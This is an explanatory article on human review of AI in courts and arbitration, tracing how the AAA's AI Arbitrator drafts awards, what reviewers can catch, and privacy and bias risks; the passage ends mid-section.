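# Human review and full automation in AI-assisted dispute resolution

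## What AI does in dispute resolution and where people review it

Dispute resolution is the settling of legal conflicts under a set procedure, in or out of court. Civil and commercial conflicts are usually about money, such as an unpaid invoice, a badly built extension, or a consumer debt that a bank has sold on. A neutral person reads what both sides have submitted, works out what happened and what the law requires, and issues a binding decision. Over the past three years, AI systems have taken on parts of this work. Most are large language models, programs that generate text by predicting likely sequences of words. Most courts and arbitral institutions that allow these systems require a person to review the result. What the review can achieve depends on which task the system did and how easily a bad decision can be undone later.

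### Courts, arbitrators and online platforms

In court adjudication, a judge who holds public office makes the decision. D Y Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, described a judgment as an exercise of public power by a person who has taken an oath, gives reasons and remains accountable through appeals (Business Standard, *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*). The losing party can usually ask a higher court to correct mistakes of law, and sometimes mistakes of fact.

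Arbitration is a private process in which the parties agree, typically in a clause of their contract, to be bound by the decision of a neutral person, the arbitrator. Courts normally enforce that decision, called the award, and have little power to cancel it, which lawyers call annulment, setting aside or vacatur. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a court may cancel an award only if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or showed bias, the law professor David Horton explained in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Courts generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning, and Horton doubts that one invented citation would be enough to cancel an award. The New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing awards across borders, has its own list of grounds. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers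 To AI In Arbitration* describes one of them, which applies when the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed.

The arbitrator also cannot simply reopen the case. According to Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*, several sets of rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large US provider, allow corrections of clerical, typographical, technical or computational errors after the award is issued, but not reconsideration of the merits. If an arbitrator misreads a contract, the mistake will therefore probably stand, so a check before the award is issued matters more than the same check in a court whose decisions can be appealed.

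Online dispute resolution moves the procedure onto a digital platform but does not by itself change who decides. The Singapore Judiciary has run its Community Justice and Tribunals System since 2017. People use it to file small claims, pay fees, manage their cases and attend hearings remotely, and a tribunal magistrate still rules on the claim. Such platforms can be limited to a narrow range of cases. Cases leave England's Online Civil Money Claims service for older channels as soon as there is more than one defendant without a lawyer, the law firm TLT noted in *Agentic AI In The Justice System* (2026), drawing on a Law Society report. Users can challenge a decision through the court's ordinary routes if a court runs the platform, but if a company runs it, their options depend mostly on the contract they accepted.

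### From transcript to ruling

The jobs that institutions give to AI form a rough scale, according to how much of the decision-maker's own judgment the output could displace.

Transcription is the most basic use of AI in dispute resolution. Judges in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, a UK tribunal, have piloted Justice Transcribe, which transcribes hearings as people talk. *Justice Transcribe in Courts*, by the Justice AI Unit at the Ministry of Justice, which made the tool, claims that it reduces note-taking and speeds up the preparation of decisions, but gives no figures. The tool also produces structured case notes, so it does some summarising as well.

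Courts are also testing AI for search. The Law Gazette reported that court staff in England and Wales have tried an assistant that draws on more than 300 internal documents to answer questions and cites the one it used. In India, a Legal Research Analysis Assistant for judges was in pilot testing in July 2026 (IANS, 2026, *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India*).

Since 2 December 2025, people with a case in Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals have been able to use an AI tool that summarises each side's position, arguments and evidence, as Mothership reported in *Making small claims at S'pore State Courts* (2025). The courts built it with the legal AI company Harvey. The Singapore Judiciary's *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users* lists magistrates as users alongside the parties, so both sides and the person deciding the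 case may start from the same summary.

Issue analysis goes beyond summary by arranging the material around the points in dispute. English judges have piloted AI to build chronologies and analyse documents, Rose (2026) wrote in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. The Ministry of Justice plans a similar trial on criminal case files in the Crown Court, according to Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court*. Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst quoted in ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, sees real value in using AI to reconcile evidence, provided the judge goes back to the original records and looks for what the system left out.

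Some systems recommend an outcome. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Default Assistant, a prototype built for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is one that a claimant wins because the defendant never responded. The prototype checks a debt buyer's filing against seven legal requirements, including that the four-year time limit for suing has not run out. It flags each requirement that the evidence fails to support and highlights the relevant quotes and tables in the original documents. Court attorneys and judges would still make the decision. The users in the published test were 66 law students.

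At the level just below the top, AI drafts the decision. The AAA's AI Arbitrator writes a draft that a human arbitrator corrects and issues, according to *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026) by the Scottish law firm Brodies. The AAA has offered it since November 2025 for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone.

There is no well-documented example from 2025 or 2026 of an AI system issuing a binding ruling that no person signed, in either ordinary civil courts or commercial arbitration. Brodies had seen no formal adoption of AI in any UK decision-making process. As of March 2026, Singapore's courts used no AI for judicial decisions or for predicting outcomes, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. The South African judge Ingrid Opperman, quoted by ITWeb, distinguished AI that helps a judge from AI that decides the case or makes the final judgment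 on whether something is correct.

A tool's position on the scale is only a guide to its influence. *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), distinguishes the machine's prediction from the judge's decision and points out that even a very accurate recommendation changes little if judges routinely disregard it. A tool lower on the scale can have more influence. For example, a summary that omits the one helpful document may determine the outcome of a case, and the judge who relied on it would have no recommendation to disagree with.

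### Where the person stands

An invented dispute shows the possible arrangements. A joiner invoices a café £6,000 for shelving. The café has paid £2,000 and refuses to pay the rest because the shelves came three weeks late. In an email, the joiner agreed to take £1,000 off for the delay, so the café owes £3,000. An AI system reads the file but misses the email, which the café attached as a photograph, and concludes that the café owes £4,000.

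The first arrangement is human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must approve each decision. An arbitrator receives the draft and the record (everything the parties have submitted), and nothing takes effect until she signs. She will find the email if she opens the attachments, but the draft alone shows correct arithmetic and no sign of a gap. The judiciary of England and Wales has chosen this arrangement for its own work. According to the position statement that Rose reports, the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output, including summaries and drafts.

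In a cheaper arrangement, a supervisor monitors the platform, which issues most orders by itself and refers a case only when it meets some condition, such as a claim above £10,000, an allegation of forgery or a low confidence score. The shelving claim meets none of these. Its confidence score may well be high, because the calculation didn't include the email. The platform issues the order for £4,000, and the supervisor learns of the problem, if at all, from a later rise in complaints.

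Alternatively, the platform may issue the order and have a person review it only if the café objects within, say, 14 days. The café is in a good position to spot this mistake because it knows about the email. But it has to read the decision, understand where the figure came from and decide whether £1,000 is worth the trouble. Many people never object. Worledge and colleagues note that defendants in Los Angeles respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, and a safeguard that waits for an objection would do little for the rest.

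With no human review, the café pays or faces enforcement. In arbitration, this differs less than it seems from having review on appeal, because a court could annul the award only on narrow grounds and would not recalculate the amount. Unless the parties have agreed on their own appeal stage, an award that no person examined beforehand may never have its merits examined.

Full automation here means that the system's decision takes effect without a person examining it first. This includes the café's case with no review, the same case with a right of appeal, and every order that goes past the monitoring supervisor without being flagged. A platform can therefore employ many human supervisors and still decide most of its cases automatically.

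### What review is meant to catch

The missing email led to an error of fact, but AI can also cause errors of law. The best-known kind is the hallucinated authority, a case, statute or passage that an AI system invents or misrepresents. Chandrachud described an Indian trial court that relied on four non-existent Supreme Court judgments, and a tribunal that cited real judgments but attributed invented passages to them. He estimates that a check exposes a non-existent citation in 30 seconds, whereas a real judgment with an invented paragraph "will pass every casual check". Checking with another AI tool may not help. ITWeb reports that in a South African case of January 2025, Judge E Bezuidenhout typed one of the lawyers' doubtful citations into ChatGPT, which wrongly confirmed that the case existed and was relevant.

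A privacy breach can occur even when the decision is correct. The café's bank statements might show its employees' wages, and a system might copy the wages into a summary that the joiner receives. Or a judge might paste the whole case file into a public chatbot.

Unfair outcomes are harder to detect in a single case. If a system accepted excuses for late delivery more readily from companies with lawyers than from people without, each order might look defensible, and the pattern would appear only across hundreds of orders. Worledge and colleagues tested for one such pattern by changing defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, and found no meaningful difference in their tool's accuracy. A judge reviewing a single file cannot run that test. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for judges in England and Wales, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), covers all three kinds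 of failure under the headings of hallucination, disclosure of private information and bias.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and their most important weakness is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for themselves. This leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

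### Why the arrangement matters now

Courts were short of review time before AI arrived. Americans file about 15 million civil cases a year in state courts, and the Los Angeles court alone sends as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases to its staff. Worledge and colleagues estimate that a research attorney there has four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen statutory requirements, in files that average about 55 pages. Law students applying the team's written guidelines needed 14 minutes. When the team audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have resulted in a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the claimant should have had to correct first. The shortage of time explains why courts want help from AI, and it also means that a human signature on a decision doesn't prove that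 a person had time to read the file.

AI is making drafting cheaper. *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (Faegre Drinker, 2026) cites savings of 35% or more from early tests of the AAA's tool, though the figure comes from the AAA itself. Once a system can produce a reasoned draft at little expense, the reviewer's hours make up much of the remaining cost, and an institution that wants to save more will be tempted to cut those hours.

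Lawmakers and institutions have begun to set limits, mostly on tasks near the top of the scale. Arbitral bodies from Vienna to Silicon Valley tell arbitrators not to delegate the decision to AI, and in January 2026 the California Senate voted for a bill that would do the same. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* notes that India's Supreme Court broke with the usual pattern on 3 June 2026 by moving from scattered guidance to draft regulations. According to Chandrachud, the draft permits AI for transcription, translation, research and case management, but forbids using it to judge a witness's credibility or a person's risk on bail.

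In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), dated 9 October, allows AI to support judicial decision-making but not replace it. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts, also rules out using AI in place of judges for final determinations. The uses that HMCTS (2026) lists as under exploration are modest ones, namely transcription, summarisation, search and anonymisation. But its general principle, as O'Reilly (2026) presents it in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*, is looser: AI systems will not make decisions "where it is essential to have human oversight". That wording leaves room for AI to make decisions, perhaps administrative ones, in which the agency does not consider oversight essential.

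## How an AI-drafted award is reviewed, step by step

The English courts have so far limited AI to supporting tasks, whereas the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) drafts the whole award in two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards. The AAA has published the rules, several FAQs and a list of software faults, which together show fairly well what each person in the process sees and when.

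Suppose a drywall firm fits out a dental clinic for a builder at a price of $60,000. The builder has paid $36,000. The firm claims the other $24,000, plus $5,500 for an extra partition. The builder answers that the contract required its written approval for any extra work and that it never gave any. It also wants $3,200 off the balance, because it had to pay another firm to replace cracked panels.

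### Consent, uploads and the choice of arbitrator

Nobody has to use the system. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the drywall firm files online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fee and the arbitrator's pay. The builder then has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the money, and the dispute moves to an ordinary AAA arbitration if the parties had already agreed to one. If the builder agrees but files nothing further, the case goes ahead without its account of the dispute.

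Both parties consent to the AI Arbitrator making a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes the AI's role more mildly, saying it "acts mainly as an analytical and summarizing tool". A builder who had seen only that page might not realise that the software proposes who should win. The parties also choose at the start between a binding and an advisory award. According to the association's *Release Notes* of 9 July 2026, the filing form used to select a binding award by default, but users now have to choose for themselves. The platform takes only claims for money and doesn't offer binding arbitration in California.

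Each side next uploads a written statement, exhibits and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round. The system describes each exhibit and authority, and the party that uploaded it can edit the description, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). If the system has mistaken the firm's invoice for a quotation, the firm will probably notice at this point. A party is less likely to notice that it forgot to upload a document, because it sees descriptions only of those it uploaded.

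A party that files in a hurry can also leave out evidence by mistake. Under the AAA's rules, the AI and the human arbitrator consider only the evidence in the parties' submissions, and a document attached to the first filing doesn't become part of a submission unless the party selects it again. If the builder attached the repair invoice for the cracked panels to its initial response and never reselected it, the invoice would be outside the record, and even an arbitrator who opened every exhibit wouldn't see it.

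The conflict check comes next. The system draws up a checklist of names from information the parties have given, and the parties confirm it. They can catch a misspelt company or a missing subsidiary, but not a connection that only the arbitrator knows about, such as an old consultancy job for the builder. The rules therefore give the arbitrator a continuing duty to disclose anything that might raise doubts about their impartiality.

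The AI Arbitrator selects the human arbitrator who will check its work, choosing from the AAA's national roster. The rules give no criteria for the selection. A party may object on grounds such as bias or a lack of diligence, in which case the AAA removes the human arbitrator and the system selects another. The parties receive the human arbitrator's name and disclosures, from which they can judge independence but not whether this person reads drafts closely.

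### What the parties can correct

Once the submissions are in, the system produces a summary of the case with each side's claims and positions, a list of key issues and a timeline. The parties then comment on the summary. According to the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, they are asked "Did I get it right?", and the human arbitrator can see their answers. The AAA's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), calls the parties the "first level of human oversight".

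The parties are well placed to check the summary and timeline because they know the dispute better than any outsider. If the summary presents the builder's objection to the partition as a complaint about its price, the builder can explain that it objects to paying at all. If the timeline entry for 4 March reads "builder approves extra partition", the builder will know that its email of that date only asked what a partition would cost. Since the July release, timeline entries have described the evidence more fully, with citations where applicable, so the builder can go straight to the document.

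But each party has a reason to correct only the mistakes that hurt it. If the summary leaves out a weak point in the drywall firm's case, the firm is unlikely to mention it. The system then depends on the builder to notice, which won't happen if the builder has stopped responding. The arbitrator also decides what to do with any comments the parties make.

The larger limit is that the parties give their feedback before the AI writes its legal analysis, which they never see. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published shortly before the launch, says that parties do not see the draft award. The current AAA product page adds that they don't see the analysis of the key issues either, only the final award as the arbitrator issues it.

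For example, the timeline might have an accurate entry for 4 March, "builder emails about extra partition", which the builder reads and accepts. The analysis might then treat the same email as written approval, and the builder would first learn of this from the signed award. Parties can see a summary of how the system understood their papers, but not what happens between that summary and the signature, although the AAA insists that the process is not a black box.

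### What the arbitrator sees

The human arbitrator can see the full record and several layers of AI output based on it. The first is a set of summaries of the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit. The National Law Review describes this step as confirming the structure the AI will use for its legal analysis.

This may be the most valuable check in the procedure, because an issue that isn't in the structure probably won't be in the award. In the drywall case, the structure might list the unpaid balance, the approval of the partition and the partition's price, but omit the $3,200 for cracked panels. If the arbitrator adds it now, the AI will analyse it along with the rest. Otherwise, the later screens will look complete, because they will show an analysis and a conclusion for every item on the list. To notice the omission, she has to read the builder's statement, since the AI's summary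 may have dropped the same point. She can't check for bad arguments or wrong totals at this stage, because the analysis and calculations don't exist yet.

The AI then analyses the issues one by one in the Award Builder, a part of the platform that only arbitrators can open, and the arbitrator gives feedback on each analysis. She can also ask a chatbot questions about the documents. At this stage she can catch any error that checking an exhibit or a legal authority would reveal, including the misread email, but not one that depends on a document outside the record or on a fact that only the parties know and neither mentioned.

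The tools that help her check can fail too. The AAA's release notes list faults that the July update repaired. The chatbot could return the same answer for different documents, and some exhibits had no description. Arbitrators could move on to the award amounts without completing the required feedback on key issues, and the system could work out an award from an unfinished issue analysis. Other faults had not been fixed by then. In certain cases, the page of case highlights may wrongly show that the claimant filed no position statement, and the analysis of key issues may not appear at all. The AAA invites users who have these problems to contact it so that it can confirm the arbitrator has all the relevant information.

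Most software has faults like these. The AAA deserves some credit for publishing them, but the notes don't give the number of cases affected. An arbitrator who relied on the highlights page might have believed that the drywall firm had filed no statement, but would have seen it immediately on opening the list of submissions.

The arbitrator next reviews the draft award. The AAA's rules call for "brief reasoning", and the draft may also cover damages, attorney's fees and the split of the arbitration costs. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it. The rules don't require her to open the exhibits or record what she checked. *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, published by Mondaq in March 2026, criticises the AAA for having issued no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator should review the submissions and the draft. The AAA does have general guidance for arbitrators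 who use AI, which Bloomberg Government summarises as requiring independent judgment and verification against trusted sources. It also gives arbitrators on these cases special training in reviewing AI analyses and holds them responsible for finding and correcting any deficiencies, but it lets them decide how much reading that takes.

The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback, and the AAA extends this only in unusual and exceptional circumstances. Accounts differ on when the arbitrator is appointed. The National Law Review places the appointment before the case summary, which would let her read the file while the parties comment. Mondaq places it after their feedback, in which case the appointment, any objections, the reading and the revision would all have to fit into those five business days.

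After the arbitrator signs the award, the AAA's usual limit on corrections applies, and the parties have ten business days to point out a slip or a miscalculation. The parties would also struggle to find out how thorough the review was. They have no draft to compare with the final award, and they agree under the rules not to call the arbitrator as a witness in later court proceedings. They can request copies of stored case documents, except those the AAA considers privileged or confidential. It is unclear whether the AAA would release a draft award.

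### A procedure for checking the draft

A Canadian provider, ADR Chambers (2026), launched a similar service for small disputes in August 2026. Its AI makes the findings and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the award to confirm that the reasoning is sound. A soundly reasoned award can still rest on an email that the system misread, so the reviewer also has to go back to the record to find that kind of error.

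She should begin by listing every claim and defence from the parties' own statements, before opening the draft. A list made afterwards tends to follow the draft's headings, so she could easily miss an issue that the AI left out. For the drywall case, the list has four entries: the $24,000 balance, the $5,500 partition, the missing written approval and the $3,200 deduction.

She marks each factual finding in the draft and traces it to an exhibit. She needs to read the exhibit itself, because the AI's description of it may contain the same mistake as the draft, and a citation to a real exhibit doesn't prove that the exhibit supports the finding. It also helps to go through the list of exhibits and ask why the draft never mentions some of them. That check would have turned up the photographed email in the café's dispute.

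The reviewer also finds each legal authority in a legal database or an official report, checks the court and the date, looks for any quoted words, and reads enough to see whether the draft states the court's decision correctly. Asking a chatbot is no substitute for these checks, as Judge Bezuidenhout's experiment with ChatGPT showed. If neither party cited the authority, the reviewer should also ask where it came from and whether the parties ought to have a chance to comment on it.

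She then recomputes each sum from the figures in the exhibits, because the draft's arithmetic can be correct even when its starting figures are wrong. She takes particular care with interest, which depends on dates as well as amounts. Finally, she goes back to her list and ticks off only the claims and defences that the draft has answered with reasons.

Here is a short draft for the drywall case, in which the precedent is as fictional as the dispute:

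> The builder approved the partition in writing on 4 March (Exhibit 3). Even without approval, a builder who watches extra work go ahead must pay for it (*Marlow v. Denby*). The unpaid balance of the contract price is $26,000. With $5,500 for the partition, the builder owes $31,500.

It reads well and the final addition is correct. It contains four errors.

| Check | What the arbitrator finds | Effect on the award |
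|---|---|---|
| Trace the finding to its exhibit | Exhibit 3 is an email in which the builder asks what a partition would cost. It approves nothing. | The $5,500 loses its factual basis |
| Open the authority | The case exists, but the builder in it had to pay because it had paid for earlier unapproved extras. Nothing similar happened here. | The $5,500 loses its legal basis too |
| Recompute the sum | $60,000 less $36,000 is $24,000 | $2,000 less |
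| Look for unanswered defences | The draft ignores the cracked panels, for which the builder claimed a deduction and supplied an invoice | Up to $3,200 less |

The errors about the email and the precedent support the same $5,500, so an arbitrator who corrected only the email might leave the amount in place because she thought the precedent was enough. Once both errors are corrected, and with no other ground for the claim in the record, the builder owes $24,000 if its argument about the panels fails and $20,800 if it succeeds. The procedure can identify this defence as an issue to decide but can't settle it, so the arbitrator has to read the invoice and any photographs and decide it herself.

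If she had signed the draft unchanged, the builder could have had the $2,000 corrected as a calculation error. It could not have had the remaining $8,700 corrected that way, even if its defence was good.

The platform lets the arbitrator edit an analysis and have the AI regenerate it. That saves typing, but the new version may differ in sentences she had already checked, so she would have to compare the two versions or recheck the affected part. Typing a small correction by hand may be safer.

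Some errors will survive this review. Checking a finding against an invoice doesn't establish that the invoice is genuine. One exhibit may also support a finding that another contradicts, and deciding between them takes judgment. The review presumably takes much longer than the 14 minutes that law students needed for an uncontested debt file in Los Angeles.

### When nobody does the check

Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in the summer of 2025 after their staff used AI. A lawyer in a shareholder lawsuit pointed out that the decision by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and included quotations that did not appear in them. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public education, in an order that named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law. He replaced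 it with a corrected version.

Both judges explained themselves in letters to the administrative office of the federal courts, and Senator Chuck Grassley made the letters public in October 2025. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. A law clerk in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the ruling. According to both letters, the chambers issued the rulings before completing their usual review.

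These cases are weak evidence about how well careful reviewers catch AI errors, because no careful review took place. They show a more basic weakness, that an institution can require a review and still publish a draft that hasn't gone through it. Software can help by blocking the next step until the reviewer has finished. The AAA's platform has such a block for the feedback on key issues, but it didn't always work until the July update. Even when the block works, it establishes only that the arbitrator filled in the screen.

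In both courts, the parties who received the ruling pointed out the problem, and Neals and Wingate could then withdraw their orders. The parties to an AI Arbitrator case also first read the reasoning when it is final, but by then the arbitrator is no longer allowed to correct a decision that rests on an invented precedent.

### What the AAA claims, and what it has not published

The AAA claims to have trained the AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with input from experts, as Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reported before the launch. "Trained" could mean that the AAA adjusted the underlying language model on the awards, used them as worked examples in its instructions to the model, or tested the system's output against them. The AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* mentions engineered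 prompts and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches passages from a defined collection and the model then writes its answer from them. This should reduce the number of invented sources, but the model can still misread a genuine one.

More awards would not by themselves make the drafts correct, because an award records what an arbitrator decided, and any biases in past awards could carry over. A reviewer would want to know how often the drafts contain a wrong finding, a wrong sum or a missing defence, but the AAA's published material on the tool does not include this error rate.

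The AAA reports 20–25% faster resolution and cost savings of 35% or more. It first published these figures as results of "early testing" in its answers to common questions of 13 October 2025. That was three weeks before the tool opened to the public, so at that point the figures can't have come from ordinary paying cases. The AAA now attributes the same percentages to "early results" on its product page, where the headline gives the cost saving as 35–45%. According to the National Law Review, the comparison is with traditional documents-only construction arbitration, so the saving over a full hearing with witnesses would be different. There is no published breakdown of the costs.

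The AAA also told Bloomberg Government that the tool can shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 days. This implies a much larger saving than 20–25%, since going from 60 days to 30 saves 50% and going from 75 to 45 saves 40%. The saving drops to 25% only when comparing the fastest ordinary case with the slowest AI-assisted one. The AAA may have measured different parts of the procedure, or updated its estimate between October and February, but it has not reconciled the figures.

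The shorter times look hard to meet under the deadlines in the rules. If the parties use all the time allowed, a case without a counterclaim takes 10 business days for the response, 30 for the three rounds of submissions and 5 for the award. That is 45 business days, or nine weeks, excluding the feedback stage. If a case finishes in 30 to 45 calendar days, either the parties filed early or the AAA starts counting after the filing date. Some of the time saved may therefore come from the parties rather than from the speed of AI drafting.

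The source of the savings matters more than their size in judging the review, because an arbitrator loses nothing by not having to type out the procedural history but may miss more by spending less time with the exhibits. The $2,500 fee has to cover both the arbitrator and the administration, and the rules don't specify how the AAA divides it or whether an arbitrator earns more for six hours of review than for one.

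There appear to be no public figures for how many cases the AI Arbitrator has handled, what share of its drafts arbitrators changed, or how many hours they spent on review. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether arbitrators correct, say, one draft in three or sign almost everything they receive. The AAA should be able to calculate at least the share of drafts changed fairly easily, since both the draft and the final award pass through its platform.

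In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026) described the tool as available only for construction disputes, with an expansion planned for later that year. The AAA's product page now offers it for commercial cases too, again only for two-party, documents-only cases. The page's headline applies the savings to both types of case, although the answers further down still link them to construction. The page doesn't describe any additional training on commercial awards.

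The AAA told Bloomberg Government that it expects to move into consumer and employment disputes eventually. The parties' feedback stage would be less reliable in those disputes. A builder and a drywall firm can both spot errors in a summary of a construction contract, but an employee without a lawyer may not recognise that the system has left out her best argument.

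## Catching privacy breaches and unfair outcomes

The arbitrator could find every error in the drywall draft by comparing it with the file, but she couldn't find a privacy breach or an unfair pattern that way. A breach may have happened weeks before the draft existed, on a computer she has no access to. An unfair pattern exists only across many cases, and she is reading one.

### Where confidential material goes

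Suppose the café in the shelving dispute uploads six months of bank statements, wages included, to prove that it paid the joiner £2,000.

The first privacy risk is that someone uploads case documents to the wrong tool. The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a British immigration judgment, concerns a solicitor who admitted putting client documents into ChatGPT. Judge Fiona Lindsley wrote that this places the information "on the internet in the public domain" and breaches client confidentiality, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, the barrister Peter Fields reasonably challenges that description and asks what happens to a document inside such a tool. A file on a provider's server isn't open to anyone with a search engine, but the party whose document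 was uploaded has still lost control over who reads it.

Usually only the person who uploaded a file to an AI tool knows that they did so. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes *Morgan v. V2X*, a US employment case in which a claimant without a lawyer refused to tell his former employer which AI tool he was using. The judge ordered him to name the tool because he appeared to have already given it confidential information.

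The provider may then pass the file on, for instance to a cloud host or to the company whose model it rents. Sometimes a file can reach an AI platform without anyone clicking "upload". The law firm Nelson Mullins has published wording for court orders that lists plug-ins, extensions, cloud-sync functions and automated workflows among the routes by which a public AI platform can reach confidential files. The provider's security staff could notice a leak, as could the customer's IT department if it records outgoing data, but the joiner, the café and the arbitrator could not.

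Stored copies of case material can remain after the case ends. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of New York ruled that a criminal defendant's exchanges with a public AI tool were not privileged, so the defendant couldn't withhold them from the prosecution. Rakoff relied partly on a privacy policy that let the provider disclose what users typed to regulators and other third parties. Clark Hill's *Pause Before You Prompt* warns that business versions may have similar terms, so a paid subscription doesn't guarantee confidentiality. In two civil cases early that year, other federal courts protected AI-assisted preparation. One reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons". These rulings determine whether an opponent may demand the material, not who at the provider can read it.

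If the provider also uses the statements to train its model, deletion becomes much harder. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical values, and no single value holds the café's payroll. A federal court in Kansas accepted in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* that retrieving data from a public tool is "practically impossible" once the tool has processed it. The court assumed that public tools train on what users submit, but whether they do depends on the provider and the settings. If the model later repeated an employee's wages to a stranger, the café would probably never find out.

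The last stage is the decision itself. Here the reviewer can remove the employees' names and wages from the text and check whether a phrase such as "the café's only pastry chef" still identifies someone. The immigration judgment calls one appellant only "UK", under an anonymity order. The order protects the appellant's identity from people who read the judgment, but it doesn't delete anything from a provider's server.

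### Controls that work before the draft

The reviewer can't recall data that has already been shared, so the effective controls come earlier. The judge in *Morgan* wrote contract terms into the protective order, the court order that limits what the parties may do with each other's documents. Under the wording reproduced by Kirkland & Ellis (2026), nobody may put confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids the provider to store or use inputs for training. The contract must also allow the provider to share inputs only with companies it needs to deliver the service, hold those companies to equally strict terms, and let the user delete the information on request. Before these orders, parties mostly settled vendor terms between themselves, as Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* points out.

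Lawyers often call a tool that meets such conditions "closed". Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Rules Some AI Chats Are Not Protected by Legal Privilege* sets a demanding standard for this. The provider must not train on prompts or outputs, expose them to regulators or third parties, or disclaim confidentiality in its terms. A court could buy access to a closed system and block public ones on its staff's computers. It would still need to read the contract, because any vendor can call its tool "closed".

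Redaction reduces the harm if the other controls fail. The café could black out the payroll lines before uploading without weakening its case, since only the payment to the joiner matters. Redaction is harder in other disputes. An employee who claims unequal pay needs her colleagues' wages in the file, so a system could replace their names with letters but not remove the figures.

Access logs record who opened or exported a file and when. They don't prevent leaks, but the institution can use them to work out whom to warn. If an arbitrator pastes an exhibit into a chatbot on her own laptop, the institution's logs will show at most the download. The American Arbitration Association's *AAAi Standards for AI in ADR* therefore place duties on the individual arbitrator as well as the administrator, including for external AI tools.

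The judge in *Morgan* acknowledged that her conditions rule out most free and cheap tools for confidential material and may therefore disadvantage people without lawyers. She imposed them anyway because she considered the risks to confidentiality real.

### Old awards as training data

People in a current case can choose what to upload, but the parties to the 1,500 or more construction awards used to train the AI Arbitrator finished their disputes before the tool existed. The American Arbitration Association says it trained the system "while protecting confidentiality", but doesn't explain how in its published answer. Removing names would help only partly, since a construction award also describes the building, the defect and the sum, and people in the trade might recognise the project from those details.

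According to a commentary on Mondaq, arbitration awards are generally confidential, but the AAA presumably treats its own internal use of them as exempt. Nancy Greenwald, commenting on the website of the dispute resolution group ACR-GNY, asked what the training data could be, given that awards rarely include detailed findings. This is one practitioner's impression, but if she is right, the awards contain less private detail to leak and less reasoning for a system to learn from.

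A company involved in one of those disputes has no obvious way to find out whether the AAA used its award. The reviewer of a new draft is unlikely to recognize material from the old awards, because she hasn't read them. If a detail from one of them turned up in the drywall draft, she would see that no exhibit supported it and delete it, assuming it was made up. The award would be correct, but nobody would report the breach.

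### Why one file can't show a disparity

Suppose a platform decides 600 claims for unpaid deliveries. Half the claimants write English as a second language, and the other half are native speakers. The two groups' cases are alike in law and evidence, but the first group wins 40% of the time and the second 50%. If the first group had won at the same rate as the second, 30 more of its claimants would have won.

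No one can pick out those 30 by reading each award on its own. One claimant lost because his complaint came late, another because her photograph had no date, and a third because an email was ambiguous. A sensible arbitrator could have decided each point either way, so each award seems reasonable. Unlike an award with a wrong sum, these are unfair only in comparison with others.

Experience doesn't help reviewers much either. If one group wins 40% of its claims and another wins 50%, a reviewer who handles 15 claims from each should expect about six wins in the first and seven or eight in the second, a difference that chance alone often produces. Even with 100 claims per group, the margin of error on that ten-point gap is about 14 points either way. An institution would need roughly 390 claims per group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance threshold.

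### Comparing outcomes across cases

With enough cases, the institution can compare how often each group wins, how much it receives, and how often reviewers change the draft. The calculation is easy, but making sure the cases are alike is harder.

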